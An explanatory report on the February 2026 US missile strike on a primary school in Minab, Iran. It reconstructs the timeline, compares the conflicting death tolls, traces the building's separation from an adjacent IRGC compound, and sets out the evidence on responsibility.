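# The Strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh School in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026

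## What happened at the school on 28 February 2026?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. The strike killed about 156 people, most of them pupils. The school stood next to a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces separate from the regular army. A wall had divided the two sites for about ten years. President Donald Trump at first blamed Iran. Open-source investigators and a UN fact-finding mission have since attributed the strike to the United States. As of November 2026, the US government had not formally accepted responsibility.

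The war grew out of a dispute over Iran's nuclear programme. Tension rose in January 2026, when Iranian security forces violently put down anti-government protests and the United States began its largest military build-up in the region since the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The US accused Iran of building up nuclear and missile programmes that threatened the US and its allies. Iran dismissed the accusation as disinformation. The two governments negotiated during February, until the US and Israel attacked Iran on the morning of the 28th.

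Operation Epic Fury is the US name for the American part of the campaign. It was run by US Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters responsible for US forces in the Middle East. The US military later said that it had struck 6,000 targets in the first two weeks. US forces used weapons including the Tomahawk, a long-range cruise missile that ships and submarines launch at programmed coordinates. Amnesty International USA (2026) says the air strikes in this phase of the war lasted from 28 February to 7 April, and cites official figures of at least 2,362 civilians killed, 383 of them children. By those figures, close to a third of the children killed were pupils at this school.

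Minab is in Hormozgan province, a little inland from the Strait of Hormuz and about 80 kilometres east of the naval base at Bandar Abbas. The 28th was a Saturday, the first day of Iran's working week, so children were in class when the war started.

### The day in order

The school had two floors, with boys on the ground floor and girls upstairs. Hengaw, a human rights group based in Norway, estimated that around 170 children were there that morning, while Iran's education ministry put the number at 264.

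The first strikes on Iran landed at about 9:45 local time. Between 10:00 and 10:15, a teacher at the school saw that Tehran was under attack. The government had not yet told schools to close. At around 11:00, Pouran Gholipour, head of the boys' section, announced that it was closing, and the girls' section did the same soon after. Staff began calling parents.

Airwars (2026), a non-profit that records civilian deaths in air campaigns, has gathered accounts of the next half hour that survivors and families gave to the press, mostly Iranian outlets. An 11-year-old called Zahra recalled teachers coming out of a meeting and dismissing the class. When the children asked why, a counsellor told them that war had started. The mother of Sobhan and Hanieh Ahmadi Teyfekani, two pupils who died, said that the teacher rang at 11:00 and that another call came minutes later, after which her husband set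 out. One teacher, Mahdieh Rasouli, sent her son and nephew to their grandfather's house, and they had barely arrived when the explosions began. Many of the bereaved parents said the strike came 30 minutes or less after the first notice of closure. Traffic and distance kept many of them from reaching the school in time.

The missiles began to land at about 11:22. Forensic Architecture, a research group at Goldsmiths, University of London, counts nine strikes on the area in roughly 90 seconds and identifies the school as the fourth building hit. Samaneh Moafi, its assistant director of research, said in an interview, Democracy Now!'s *Trump Says Images of Bombed Iran School Could Be "AI"* (2026), that the first missile landed 130 metres from the school and the one that hit the school followed ten seconds later. That left far too little time to evacuate the building. Mohammad Taha, a nine-year-old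 boy, was playing in the yard when he heard the first explosion and ran inside to his classroom.

The explosion destroyed more than half of the school. The roof came down and much of the upper floor fell onto the lower one, burying people who had survived the blast. Some of them suffocated. Parents who had set out to collect their children arrived to find them under the rubble. A teacher and friends helped Zahra, whose corridor had collapsed, climb down the debris, and a man lifting rubble told her to run. Outside, parents were shouting their children's names. Rescuers thought nine-year-old Fatemeh Habashi was dead and were about to put her in a body bag. Her uncle argued with them, and after a few minutes she moved a leg.

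People dug with their hands at first and later used shovels and cranes. Drop Site News, a US investigative outlet, reported that security forces tried to push families back because they feared another attack there. Videos taken between 12:30 and 13:15 show relatives and aid workers still searching. They brought several children out alive in that period, including 11-year-old Parastesh Zaeri.

Posts about strikes in Minab appeared on social media shortly after 11:30. Iranian news outlets began reporting the attack at 13:47. They called the building a girls' school and gave a toll of five, which they expected to rise. At about 14:30, while families and rescuers were still at the site, another wave of missiles hit the area.

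### How investigators fixed the times

Accounts from the first weeks put the strike earlier, between 10:23 and 10:45. The governor of Hormozgan gave the 10:45 figure. The 10:23 figure seems to have been a lower limit, because analysts could say only that the damage in the compound occurred some time after it, and readers then took the interval between the two figures as the estimate. Some reports also conflated the start of the war with the destruction of the school. Al Jazeera's *Iran girls' school targeting likely 'deliberate'* (2026), from 3 March, describes missiles falling as the pupils began their studies.

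Hardly anyone outside Iran could correct this. AFP's *What we know about alleged strike on Iran school* (2026) explained on 9 March that the agency had not been able to reach the site because foreign media need explicit permission from the Iranian authorities. According to IranWire, the news agencies Fars and Tasnim, both close to the IRGC, illustrated early reports with AI-generated images, so anyone building a timeline first had to separate authentic footage from the rest.

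The current timeline comes mainly from two publications of 16 July 2026, Forensic Architecture's *Airstrikes on Minab Primary School* and Sky News's *Iran School Bombing: Anatomy of a Strike*. The work took about four and a half months. According to Televisual, Sky's Data and Forensics team collected and checked videos, photographs, satellite images and witness testimony, and Forensic Architecture used this material to build a three-dimensional model of the school and its surroundings. Such a model lets researchers work out where a camera stood and which building smoke is rising from. Sky also sent its international affairs editor, Dominic Waghorn, to Minab to meet survivors and bereaved families for an accompanying film.

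Both publications draw on the same body of evidence, so their agreement on 11:22 is not independent confirmation. Bellingcat, a group that investigates using public material, provides a separate check. In March it had already used the position of the sun to estimate when videos of the attack were filmed. The direction of a shadow at a known place and date indicates the time of day, so footage with recognisable buildings can be roughly timed. Bellingcat's *Two Waves of Bombing* also applied the method to footage of the damaged school and concluded that the school was hit in the first of two waves. MiGFlug's *Two Waves Over Minab*, an aviation blog's summary of the same work, puts the first wave somewhere between 11:00 and 12:00.

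Fooziyeh Zakeri, a teacher injured in the strike, said it happened at around 11:16, and the Iranian newspaper Etemad gave the time as 11:20. The first social media posts came shortly after 11:30. A strike at 10:45 would have come before the phone calls that parents remember receiving at 11:00. The start of the bombing is therefore known to within a few minutes, but no one outside the two teams can confirm a time as precise as 11:22.

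The order of the explosions is more certain than the clock time, because a continuous recording shows the order even if the hour is unknown. One of Bellingcat's videos, filmed from just over 2.5 kilometres away, shows at least ten missiles arriving in about 50 seconds, with the fourth explosion in the area of the school. Forensic Architecture reports nine strikes in 90 seconds, but also places the school fourth.

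Satellite images cannot establish the number of strikes. Human Rights Watch's *Annotated satellite image* (2026), taken on 4 March, shows at least eight impact sites across the compound and the school, and NPR (2026) found that the strikes had hit half a dozen buildings besides the school. But an image taken four days later shows the damage from both waves together, and two missiles that hit the same building can leave what looks like a single impact site.

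The closure time of about 11:00 comes from memory, although staff and several families remember it in much the same way. The first news report has a published timestamp of 13:47, making it the most exact point in the chronology. Moafi places the afternoon wave after the first news reports, and Bellingcat puts it at least an hour after the first wave. A time of about 14:30 fits both accounts, but could be off by some minutes in either direction.

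### The reports of a second strike

Many accounts say that a second strike followed the first, and often call it a "double tap", a further attack on or near the same place that may hit survivors and people who come to help. They have used the phrase for three different events at Minab: another missile hitting the school soon after the first, the hit on the clinic next door, and the afternoon wave.

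The best-known testimony appears in Middle East Eye's *Iranian girls killed by 'double-tap' strikes on Minab school* (2026), published on 4 March. Two Red Crescent medics and a bereaved father described a second missile that killed children who had survived the first. One medic said that after the first hit the principal and a teacher moved a group of pupils to the prayer hall and phoned their parents, and that the next missile struck the hall. Few of those inside survived. The father, whom the outlet called Rohollah, said the school rang to say it had been attacked and asked him to fetch his daughter. She was in the prayer hall when the second missile struck, before he could reach her, and he recognised her only by the school bag she was holding.

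Survivors who were in or beside the building also describe two missiles, but with much less time between them. Zakeri was in the yard with her preschool class when the first one hit the school steps, and she said the second hit less than a minute later. Zahra said that her classroom windows shattered and that the second missile came a few seconds later.

These accounts are hard to reconcile. By Forensic Architecture's timing, the salvo lasted about 90 seconds and the school was first hit about ten seconds in, so a second missile from the same salvo could have hit it no more than about 80 seconds later. A principal could hardly have gathered a group of frightened children, taken them to another room and phoned their parents in that time. Either the gap was longer than any reconstruction has found or, as seems more likely, the witnesses have the order of events slightly wrong. Staff had been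 phoning parents since about 11:00 and keeping children together until someone collected them, so witnesses could easily have misremembered calls made before the first explosion, or the move to the prayer hall, as coming after it. The medic was also repeating what survivors had told him. Rohollah's memory is harder to explain this way, because he took the call himself and was definite that the school had already been attacked. The time of the call in his phone records would show whether he is right.

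The number of missiles that hit the school is also disputed. Ali Farhadi, the education ministry's spokesman, told NBC News that the school was attacked three times, and Minab's mayor gave the same number. AP (2026), in a reconstruction published in July, reported at least one missile. Later findings, including those the UN fact-finding mission reported in September, put the number at two. Jeremy Scahill, lead author of a Drop Site News investigation based on interviews with survivors, parents and first responders, also described at least two direct hits in Democracy Now!'s *The School That Became a Grave* (2026). Part of the disagreement may come from differences in what people count as part of the school. For example, Airwars' count of at least two missiles includes the pharmacy next door.

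If the two missiles hit about a minute apart or less, they were part of one planned salvo. The second killed children who might otherwise have lived, but nobody could have fired it because they saw rescuers, since there were none yet.

The Shahid Absalan clinic stood beside the school, and by some accounts its staff were already treating wounded children when a missile went through its roof. Iranian authorities called this a follow-up attack. Several reports place it shortly after the strike on the school, but Bellingcat's work, as summarized by MiGFlug, places the damage to the clinic and some other buildings at least an hour after the first wave, when the school was already in ruins. If that is right, the clinic was hit in the afternoon wave, and two of the three "second strikes" are the same event. The later time would also fit better with the reports of wounded children, who could not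 have been under treatment there within seconds of the first explosions.

The afternoon wave comes closest to what people usually mean by a double tap, because it fell close to people who had come to help. About three hours had passed, and a crowd of parents and rescuers had gathered. Scahill stressed that the US launched more strikes "as first responders came, as parents came". The location fits the term less well, because the buildings known to have been hit in this wave were the clinic and others in and around the compound, and no investigation has reported a further hit on the school. The number of people killed in this wave is not known. The Minab prosecutor's list of the dead includes no rescue workers, and its only medical worker is a pharmacy technician from the clinic. It is not known whether US commanders were aiming at the people in the ruins. No one has produced evidence that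 they were, and a plan to destroy the compound in stages would also explain the strikes.

### Could US forces have held back the afternoon wave?

Forensic Architecture argues that the hours between the two waves matter whatever the intention was. It says that after Iranian media reported a strike on a school, US forces had an opportunity to reassess their initial misidentification of the building before firing again. In the Democracy Now! interview, Moafi called that opportunity "ample".

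The argument depends on how much time there was to stop the wave at about 14:30, which came 43 minutes after the first news report at 13:47. In that time someone had to notice the report, connect a girls' school in Minab with a set of coordinates on that morning's target list, and alert whoever could stop the next launch. Counting from the first social media posts, shortly after 11:30, gives nearly three hours, but those posts had less detail and were easier to miss on a day of strikes across the whole country. The US military had its own means of checking what it had hit, and would not normally depend on Iranian news for that. Bloomberg News reported in September that Pentagon staff knew within hours that the US was responsible. That helps the argument only if "within hours" means before 14:30, in which case the argument becomes much stronger.

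It also assumes that the missiles could still be stopped. A Tomahawk flies at roughly 880 kilometres an hour, so one launched from more than about 600 kilometres away would already have been in the air when the first news report appeared. It might still have been diverted, since operators can give the missile a new target in flight.

The later wave does not appear to have been aimed at the school, so an officer who learned at 14:00 that the morning's fourth target had been a primary school might still have regarded the remaining buildings in the compound as military targets. The reason not to fire would have been the parents, ambulances and diggers spread over several hundred metres around the compound wall. Videos from 12:30 onwards show that anyone watching the site could have seen them.

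## How many people were killed, and why do the figures differ?

The best-supported death toll is 156, which Minab's prosecutor, Ebrahim Taheri, announced on 9 April 2026. It consists of 120 pupils, 35 adults and an unborn child. Iranian officials had earlier reported 168 deaths, which Iranian state media still use, and US media often reported "at least 175".

### The count as Iran announced it

Iranian state media first reported five deaths, then raised the number to 24, 40, 53, 65 and 85 during the first day, according to Hengaw's *Dozens of schoolgirls killed in missile strike near IRGC base in Minab* (2026). Oman Observer's *85 killed in a strike on Iran school* (2026) attributes the figure of 85 to the prosecutor's office. By that evening the prosecutor had confirmed 108 deaths, the figure given in IntelliNews' *US missiles kill 108 children in strike on school in Iran* (2026).

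On Sunday 1 March, Taheri said 148 people had been killed and 95 wounded. The Journal's *Death toll from missile strike on girls' school rises to nearly 150* took these figures from Mizan, the judiciary's news agency. Taheri's office also put the death toll at 150 that day, and by the evening the reported toll had reached 165.

The figure of 168 appeared at about the same time. *What Happened at the Bombed School in Minab?* (Eikdar, 2026), a sceptical review for IranWire, traces it to the Mehr news agency, which quoted education officials as the search ended. The officials said that 168 people had died and that only 99 had been fully identified. Fars repeated the figure during the funerals on 3 March.

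The source of the figure 175 is less clear. Bellingcat wrote on 8 March that 175 people had reportedly died, and a group of House Democrats used "at least 175" in a letter four days later. No breakdown from Iranian officials adds up to that number. Confusion with national figures may have played a part. According to HRANA, a news agency run by Iranian human rights activists, the education ministry said on 2 March that 171 pupils had died nationwide, most of them in Minab. The Iranian news channel AkhbareFori (2026) reported the ministry's national figure a day earlier as 149, which was easy to mistake for Taheri's 148. The origin of 153, which also circulated, is unclear.

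By the time Taheri lowered the toll, 168 had become a symbol. Iran's negotiators in the talks with the US called themselves "Minab 168", and its footballers arrived at the World Cup wearing "#168" pins, as AP reported. Press TV's *Minab's school bell rings through grief* (2026), published by Iran's state broadcaster on 25 September, still referred to "168 martyred children". That phrase was already wrong in March, because the 168 included teachers and parents. The English edition of a report by Mohammadi (2026), in *The Children of Minab*, gives 167 dead students in its title but 110 students among 168 dead in its introduction.

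### The prosecutor's figure of 156

Taheri's breakdown, which Airwars quotes from the Turkish agency Anadolu, can be compared with two that Iranian sources published on 3 March. One came from Mizan, and the other, a handwritten list from Minab's governor, Mohammad Radmehr, covered only pupils.

| | Governor, 3 March | Mizan, 3 March | Prosecutor, 9 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boys | 44 | 66 | 73 |
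| Girls | 76 | 54 | 47 |
| Teachers | – | 26 | 26 |
| Parents | – | 4 | 7 |
| School bus driver | – | – | 1 |
| Clinic pharmacy technician | – | – | 1 |
| Unborn child | – | – | 1 |
| Total | 120 | 150 | 156 |

All three lists have 120 pupils and the same number of teachers. (Eikdar gives Mizan's total for pupils as 110, but 66 and 54 make 120. The same mistake may explain the 110 in Mohammadi.) Mizan's itemised count was therefore already 150 when other officials were announcing 168. Over the next five weeks, three parents, the driver, the technician and the unborn child were added to it. The total Taheri then announced was 12 lower than the officials' figure but six higher than Mizan's original count.

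The reported split between boys and girls changed, and no official has explained why. Forensic staff may have initially misrecorded the sex of some badly damaged bodies. Officials had also spent days calling Shajareh Tayyebeh a girls' school, which may have affected the governor's list.

The figures also differ slightly because some include the unborn child of Zohreh Shahriyari, a teacher who was six months pregnant. State television left the child out when it repeated the breakdown on 28 April, so Dawn's *Iran says Minab school strike death toll 155* (2026) gives 155. AFP's August reporting from Minab, in The Straits Times' *Six months on, grief still raw for Iran school parents* (2026), also gives "at least 155".

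### Why the total rose and then fell

The death toll rose over the first two days because rescuers were still bringing out bodies. Bahram Gol-Azin, whose son Arash died, told Etemad that clearing the rubble took nearly 30 hours (Hazrati, 2026). That puts the end of the work late on Sunday afternoon, shortly before the count reached 165.

Taheri said only that the later, lower figure followed detailed investigations. The most likely explanation for the fall is that officials had counted parts of the same body as different people. In the first days, the head of the judiciary in Hormozgan said that 140 of the dead had been identified and that work continued on another 25, which makes a total of 165. If some of the unidentified remains belonged to children already among the 140, that total was too high.

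The conditions made such mistakes likely. Mohammadreza Ahmadi, who lost two children, told Etemad that the hospital ran out of body bags and staff put children in plastic sheeting. When the morgue filled up, a local shrimp farmer lent his cold store near the port of Tiab, about 30 kilometres away. Parts of one child could easily have ended up in separate bags at the two sites. Gol-Azin recognised his son by a sock and two partly fused toenails.

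DNA testing corrects this sort of error. Laboratories compare remains with samples from relatives, and when two fragments have the same profile, they belong to one person. The same province revised a toll for this reason after an explosion at the Shahid Rajaee port in April 2025. The Financial Express' *Iran revises port blast death toll to 57* reported that the province's chief justice cut the number of dead from 70 to 57 because some body parts collected separately had come from the same people. This does not prove that the same thing happened in Minab.

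Duplicate names may also have raised the early totals, though no official has mentioned any. There is less reason to think that the early totals included deaths elsewhere in the compound. Taheri's list has no category for IRGC personnel, and there is no evidence that any were counted earlier and then removed.

### Remains found later, and the missing children

Search teams returned to the site in the summer, and Press TV's *Search finds more remains of 32 Minab school victims* (2026) reported the results on 21 July. Officials said that DNA tests had matched 62 fragments to 32 pupils, and the town buried the remains on 22 July. The published numbers vary slightly. Press TV's *In the rubble of Minab school, 62 body parts of 32 students* (2026) gives 62 fragments in its headline but 68 in its summary, and IRNA's *Newly identified remains of Minab school massacre victims laid to rest* (2026)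 refers to 34 victims.

These finds did not raise the death toll. By April, forensic experts had identified all the bodies they had, and only one child was still missing, according to Al Jazeera's *Makan Nasiri, the only child still missing from the school bombed*. The explosion had damaged the bodies so badly that parts of more than a quarter of the dead pupils were still in or around the ruins nearly five months after the strike, which makes double counting in the first week more plausible.

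Officials have contradicted each other about the missing. In April Taheri said that all of the 156 dead had been identified and buried except Makan Nasiri, a first-grader. By August the search was for three children. On 13 September Abbas Masjedi, head of Iran's Legal Medicine Organisation, said that every body from Minab had been identified except one, whose condition made identification impossible. On 22 September a spokesperson for the Hormozgan judiciary said that the remains of three pupils had not been found: Nasiri, Masiha Salari and Amirali Jadavi.

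The two September statements can both be true, because Masjedi was referring to an unidentified body and the spokesperson to three boys with no identified remains. The body may be one of those boys. Taheri's statement is harder to reconcile with the other two. Either he was wrong to say that Salari and Jadavi had been identified and buried, or they were not among his 156 and the toll should be 158. An error about the burials seems more likely, since the number of pupils had stayed at 120 from early March. Jadavi's family said that nothing of his was found except one shoe, and officials may have accepted belongings as identification. Press TV's *World Children's Day* (2026) reports that Salari, whom it calls Masih, was buried in Eslamabad, but that could be a symbolic grave like the one prepared for Nasiri.

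### The pupils present and the injured

Some observers doubted the toll of 165 because of the school's size. Hengaw pointed out on 1 March that the prosecutor had put total enrolment at 170, which would have meant almost every pupil had died. The enrolment figure almost certainly covered only the girls. *Airstrike on Girls' School "Shajareh Tayyebeh" in Minab*, by the Baloch human rights group BHRG, puts the number of girls in the morning shift at about 170. Hazrati puts enrolment at 174 girls, 186 boys and 43 preschool children, 403 in all.

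The education ministry's figure of 264 may be attendance that morning, but nobody has shown how it was calculated. Even fewer people were probably still inside when the missiles hit, because parents had been collecting children for about 20 minutes. In one class of 22, parents picked up 14 children in time, and the other eight died with their teacher, Nasim Neyestani.

The most commonly cited number of injured is 95, which comes from the prosecutor, Taheri. CGTN's *Death toll at Iranian school in Minab rises to 165* (2026) gives 96. Fars reported 110, but the education ministry gave the same number for pupils injured across the country, so it probably does not refer to this school. Airwars includes the ministry's figure among its sources and gives a range of 95 to 111. It has names for fewer than 20 of the injured, so the figure of 95 still depends largely on the prosecutor's statement.

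### How far others have confirmed the toll

Iran shut down the internet on the first day of the war, and AP found that families feared retribution for speaking. Hengaw said it could not verify the toll. Several counts that seem separate therefore come from the same officials. BHRG took its figure of 108 pupils from the prosecutor, and in March Amnesty International repeated Mizan's breakdown. In September, after AP had visited the school and the graveyard, PBS's *The Iranian school struck in the war's earliest attacks* still attributed the number of dead pupils to Iranian officials.

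Two early reports came from people in contact with the town. Shiva Amelirad, who represents Iran's teachers' unions abroad, told Time on 1 March that at least 108 children had died. A Minab resident told AP that doctors at the hospital had estimated at least 108 bodies by the end of the first day and thought this was an undercount. Both figures match the one the prosecutor had already announced, so the sources may have been repeating it.

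Eikdar tried to check the toll against photographs. Pictures from 3 March showed far fewer than a hundred graves, and Fars's photographs of the funeral showed roughly 50 coffins. This is weak evidence that the toll was exaggerated, because photographs of one cemetery can only give a minimum. Many of the dead had not been identified by then, and one boy's funeral took place about a month later. Human Rights Watch found that some families had buried their children outside Minab, and Mohammad Mehdi Jangichi Minabi's grave is in a park opposite his parents' home.

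The victims' names are a better test of the death toll. Middle East Eye began collecting names and ages when the toll stood at 165. *The 11:30 Crime; the Minab Wound*, by Iran's foreign ministry, includes details of the dead, but the subtitle of the Persian edition says that it covers only "a number of" them. AP wrote in July that there was still no public list of the names.

In the most thorough check, Airwars looked for sources other than the prosecutor for each of his 156 dead and found them for 152. Many of these sources were Iranian outlets, which the state can influence, but they also included relatives' posts, sports clubs and interviews in foreign newspapers. It would be very hard to invent so many children along with their siblings, cousins and football coaches. Airwars' list and Taheri's also both include 26 staff and seven parents among the dead.

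Airwars currently counts 157 to 168 dead, including 123 to 125 children. The lower total leaves out the bus driver, whose name is unknown. The Airwars list seems to include two boys twice, Jadavi and a seven-year-old who appears as both Amir-Ghasem Zaeri and Amir Ghasemzaei. Without the repeats, the minimum would be 155, including 121 children. Airwars found another two children only on the prosecutor's list. Counting them brings the number of children to 123, three more than Taheri's 120. The extra three may be children he missed, or further repeats under different spellings.

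## What was the building, and how close was it to the military base?

The school building used to be part of the base. In 2013 it stood inside the wall of the IRGC Navy's Sayyid al-Shuhada compound. By October 2016 it had its own wall and gates, with no checkpoint. The site on the other side of the wall still belonged to the IRGC in 2026, but it is unclear how much military work went on there.

### The site in satellite images

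The earliest dated image in Amnesty International's *Amnesty’s research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026), from 20 October 2013, shows a single walled compound with raised guard posts and a controlled entrance. By 28 October 2016, new walls in the north-east separated two buildings from the rest, the compound had three new gated entrances, and two of the guard posts were gone. Shiva Amelirad, the teachers' union representative, told Amnesty that the school building had once been the compound's command headquarters.

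Human Rights Watch's *Investigate Iran School Attack as a War Crime* (2026) dates the inner wall more narrowly, to between February and September 2016, based on a review of about 40 public images from the past 25 years. A street entrance without a security post appeared in the same months, and two watchtowers less than 50 metres from the building came down that year.

Others date the change earlier. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* reports that a wall already separated the building from the base in mid-2015. Samaneh Moafi of Forensic Architecture told Democracy Now! that all architectural signs of a military presence were gone by October 2015. The work may have happened in stages, and different teams may have dated different parts of it. A former principal told NBC News (2026) that the school opened in 2015, so pupils may have moved in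 before the last wall was finished. Even by the latest of these dates, the school had been separate from the base for more than nine years when the missiles hit it.

The lines of a football pitch were visible in the yard by August 2017. By 2018 the walls were blue and pink, colours that Moafi says marked the boys' and girls' schools. Amnesty found fresh paint in later images. An image from Monday 1 December 2025 shows people in front of the building.

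Between 2022 and 2024, new internal walls divided the rest of the compound into sections with their own gates. Brumfiel and Hurt, reporting for NPR, found that the section containing the Shahid Absalan clinic was walled off in 2022–23. Hossein Salami, then the IRGC's commander-in-chief, opened the clinic in January 2025. By February 2026 the compound had at least seven entrances besides the school's. Treating everything inside the 2013 perimeter as one military site would by then have combined several separate premises, including a primary school and a clinic.

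### Why the published distances differ

Reports put the school anywhere from right beside the base to 600 metres away, largely because they measured different distances. The New York Times (2026) called the base "adjacent", which is accurate because the school and the compound shared a wall. Amnesty measured about 74 metres from the school to the nearest structure targeted in the compound. CNN's figure of roughly 200 feet (61 metres), quoted in Nepal News' *Death toll rises to 153 in girls’ School strike in southern Iran* (2026), is probably a similar measurement. Brumfiel and Hurt put the school less than 100 yards (91 metres) from the base's perimeter, an upper limit that is compatible with a shared wall. Forensic Architecture's 130 metres is the distance from the school to where the first missile landed.

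AFP gives two longer distances, 238 metres to the clinic and 286 metres to the "Seyed al-Shohada IRGC cultural complex". These were probably measured to gates or map markers. Human Rights Watch located signs for the clinic and the cultural complex at two entrances 60 metres apart on the main road, close to the 48-metre difference between AFP's figures. If the distances were measured that way, the clinic building may have been less than 238 metres from the school, though "next door" still seems a loose description.

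BBC News' *At least 153 dead after reported strike on school, Iran says* (2026) gives the figure of about 600 metres but does not say where the measurement starts or ends. It cannot be the distance from the school to the buildings that were attacked, because Reuters found signs of at least seven explosions along a line of roughly 325 metres, with the school at its northern end. The article came out before investigators had published images of the damage, and the BBC may have used a misplaced map marker or had another IRGC site in mind. The article also describes the base as a previous target, but neither Amnesty nor Human Rights Watch mentions earlier damage to this compound.

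### Who ran the school and who went there

The school had a formal tie to the IRGC. Archived web pages that Reuters examined list it among 59 schools run by the Persian Gulf Martyrs' Cultural Educational Institute, a network affiliated with the IRGC. Mohammadi names the same institute as the school's supervisor. According to Eikdar, the IRGC Navy manages the Shajareh Tayyebeh schools as a network, and they are considered more religiously conservative than ordinary Iranian schools.

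Mohammadi writes that the school at first took only children from Navy families and later admitted others for a fee of 20 million tomans. Navy families still had priority. Al Jazeera found enrolment notices on Baleh, an Iranian messaging app, in a channel for preschool parents at one of the network's schools. The notices listed separate first-grade registration days for the children of IRGC Navy members and for everyone else. Eikdar's local sources also said that Navy families had priority in Minab.

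Amnesty's contacts said the pupils included children of IRGC personnel and children from low-income families, some of them from the Baluchi minority. Many travelled from villages. Airwars cites a Baloch documentation group that traced most of the pupils and teachers to a few places, including Bandar Kurgan and the village of Kalawi. One bereaved father, Hassan Salari, is a carpenter who rents his home. None of these accounts gives the share of pupils who had a parent in the IRGC. It is also hard to see how the poorer families paid the fee Mohammadi mentions, unless the school reduced it for some of them.

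The boys and girls had separate floors and yards. Mohammadi puts the boys upstairs, but the Iranian news agency ISNA and Forensic Architecture put the girls there, and survivors' accounts agree. Ana, a pupil who broke her pelvis, remembered the blast throwing her down the stairs to a spot near the entrance of the boys' school. The network's website listed a girls' school and a boys' school in Minab separately, although they seem to have shared an address. That may be one reason so many early reports mentioned only a girls' school.

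There is no evidence that the IRGC used the building for military purposes after it became a school. Human Rights Watch looked for such evidence and found none, though its researchers could not safely speak to witnesses. Forensic Architecture reconstructed the interior, including the decorations in each classroom, from photographs and videos on the school's website. Moafi said the team had checked every room and found none hidden for another use. The reconstruction might omit something the school chose not to photograph, but footage from after the strike also shows desks and benches under the rubble.

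### Was the compound still in military use?

Minab's mayor, the former principal and a local education official told NBC News that the base had closed about 15 years earlier and that all military personnel had moved out. That would put the closure at around 2011, which is hard to reconcile with the guard posts and controlled entrance visible in October 2013. Local officials also had a reason to play down any military presence. They may still be right that the troops left, if the IRGC kept the property for other purposes.

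The IRGC certainly kept part of the compound. Its navy ran the clinic, and an undated photograph of the main entrance shows a sign with the IRGC logo and a word meaning "barracks" or "unit". Amnesty identified two probable new guard positions in the December 2025 image. Amnesty, which also criticises Iran for having a school there, says the compound belonged to the Asif Missile Brigade, an IRGC Navy unit responsible for coastal defence. Al Jazeera places the brigade's headquarters at the site. The school gave its address as "behind Asef Brigade", which suggests that local people still associated the place with the unit, although an address can keep the name of a landmark long after it has closed.

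Other evidence points to less military uses. Forensic Architecture concluded that the compound's operations were "likely administrative in nature". *Investigating Israeli Claims of an Iranian Missile Strike on Minab School* (2026), by the Arabic fact-checking service Misbar, describes it as a walled complex believed to house civil services for IRGC Navy staff. The sign at the southern entrance read "Seyyed Al-Shohada Cultural and Educational Complex". Moafi said the immediate surroundings also included a café, a supermarket and a car wash, and that the school held award ceremonies in the cultural centre. The IRGC seems to have converted parts of the old base to civilian use one at a time, starting with the school.

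The most serious claim of military use comes from an online chat and remains unsupported. The Insider quotes a user who said that he was from Minab, that an IRGC munitions warehouse stood behind the school, and that Israel had carried out the strike. Amnesty's images show burn marks across much of the compound, which might seem to support the warehouse claim, but Human Rights Watch thinks the two buildings with fire damage were probably hit directly. Neither organisation reports the secondary explosions that burning ammunition tends to cause.

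The lack of known IRGC deaths does not settle the matter either. Iran may not have disclosed military losses, and the attack on Minab came more than an hour and a half after the first strikes on the country, so anyone working in the compound had time to leave.

Reuters could not confirm that the IRGC was still using the base on 28 February. Human Rights Watch said in its first report that the extent of military use "was not immediately apparent". A few days later, it said in *US School Attack Findings Show Need for Reform, Accountability* (2026) that nobody had presented evidence of a military objective in or near the school grounds. The IRGC Navy probably still did some administrative work in the compound, perhaps for the missile brigade. The published evidence does not establish that the compound was an active brigade headquarters or that the base had closed 15 years earlier.

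### What a check before the strike could have found

Besides the satellite image from 1 December 2025, Human Rights Watch used one of the compound taken on 19 February 2026, nine days before the attack. Another image, taken at 10:23 on the morning of the strike, shows the school still intact.

Someone comparing a recent image with one from 2013 would have seen that the building was no longer inside the base. It had a separate wall and unguarded gates onto the street. Barracks can also have a sports pitch, but pink and blue walls around the yards are much less likely on a military site. People were also visible outside the entrances on school days. All of this could be seen without classified imagery. New Lines Magazine's *The Bombing of an Iranian School* notes that the coloured walls were visible on Google Earth as far back as eight years ago.

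An online search would have identified the building more directly. A copy of the school's website archived in 2025 has photographs of girls in pink and white uniforms, in class and at play, and gives the address as Alley No. 9 off Resalat Boulevard. Forensic Architecture found pictures from as recently as January 2026, along with others of book fairs and a Mother's Day ceremony. A local business directory listed the school and showed a photograph of the alley with a sign reading "Girls School". Several neighbouring businesses had active social media accounts.

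A military analyst, however, would normally start with coordinates and might not know the school's name. Online maps could have provided it, but Eikdar found that some labelled the site "Sayyid al-Shuhada Barracks", while others showed the "Shajareh Tayyebeh IRGC Navy Girls' School of Minab". The first label would have seemed to confirm the outdated US record of the building as part of the base. The second would have led an analyst to the website within minutes. Eikdar was writing five days after the strike, so someone may have added or changed the labels in the meantime. But the satellite images are dated, and the wall and gates had been visible in them since 2016.

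## Was Iran responsible, as Trump said, or the United States?

The United States carried out the strike. President Trump said on 7 March 2026 that Iran had done it, and in late June he still doubted that US forces were to blame, but nobody has published evidence of an Iranian missile. Satellite images, videos, missile fragments, the US military's account of where it was striking, and officials' descriptions of the Pentagon's inquiry all point to US forces. Some of this evidence is weaker than the early coverage suggested, and the best-known video does not show the missile that hit the school.

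### What US officials said

Captain Tim Hawkins, a CENTCOM spokesman, gave the first US response on 1 March, saying the command was aware of reports of civilian harm and was looking into them. On 4 March Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the Pentagon was investigating whether the missile was American, and that the US "would not deliberately target a school". Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth said much the same that day. The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, suggested the death toll was "propaganda" that journalists had "fallen for", according to an article on the news aggregator Newswav.

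Trump blamed Iran on 7 March, when a reporter on Air Force One asked whether the US had bombed the school. He said that, based on what he had seen, the strike "was done by Iran", whose munitions "have no accuracy whatsoever". The reporter then asked Hegseth whether this was true. Hegseth replied that the Pentagon was "certainly investigating" and added that only Iran targets civilians. FactCheck.org reported the exchange in *Without Providing Evidence, Trump Pins School Bombing on Iran* (2026).

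Two days later, at a press conference in Miami, Trump gave a different argument. When a reporter mentioned footage of a Tomahawk, Trump said that he had not seen it, that the Tomahawk was "very generic" and sold to other countries, and that Iran "also has some Tomahawks". Another reporter asked why he was the only person in his government saying this. He answered, "Because I just don't know enough about it," and promised to accept whatever the investigation found.

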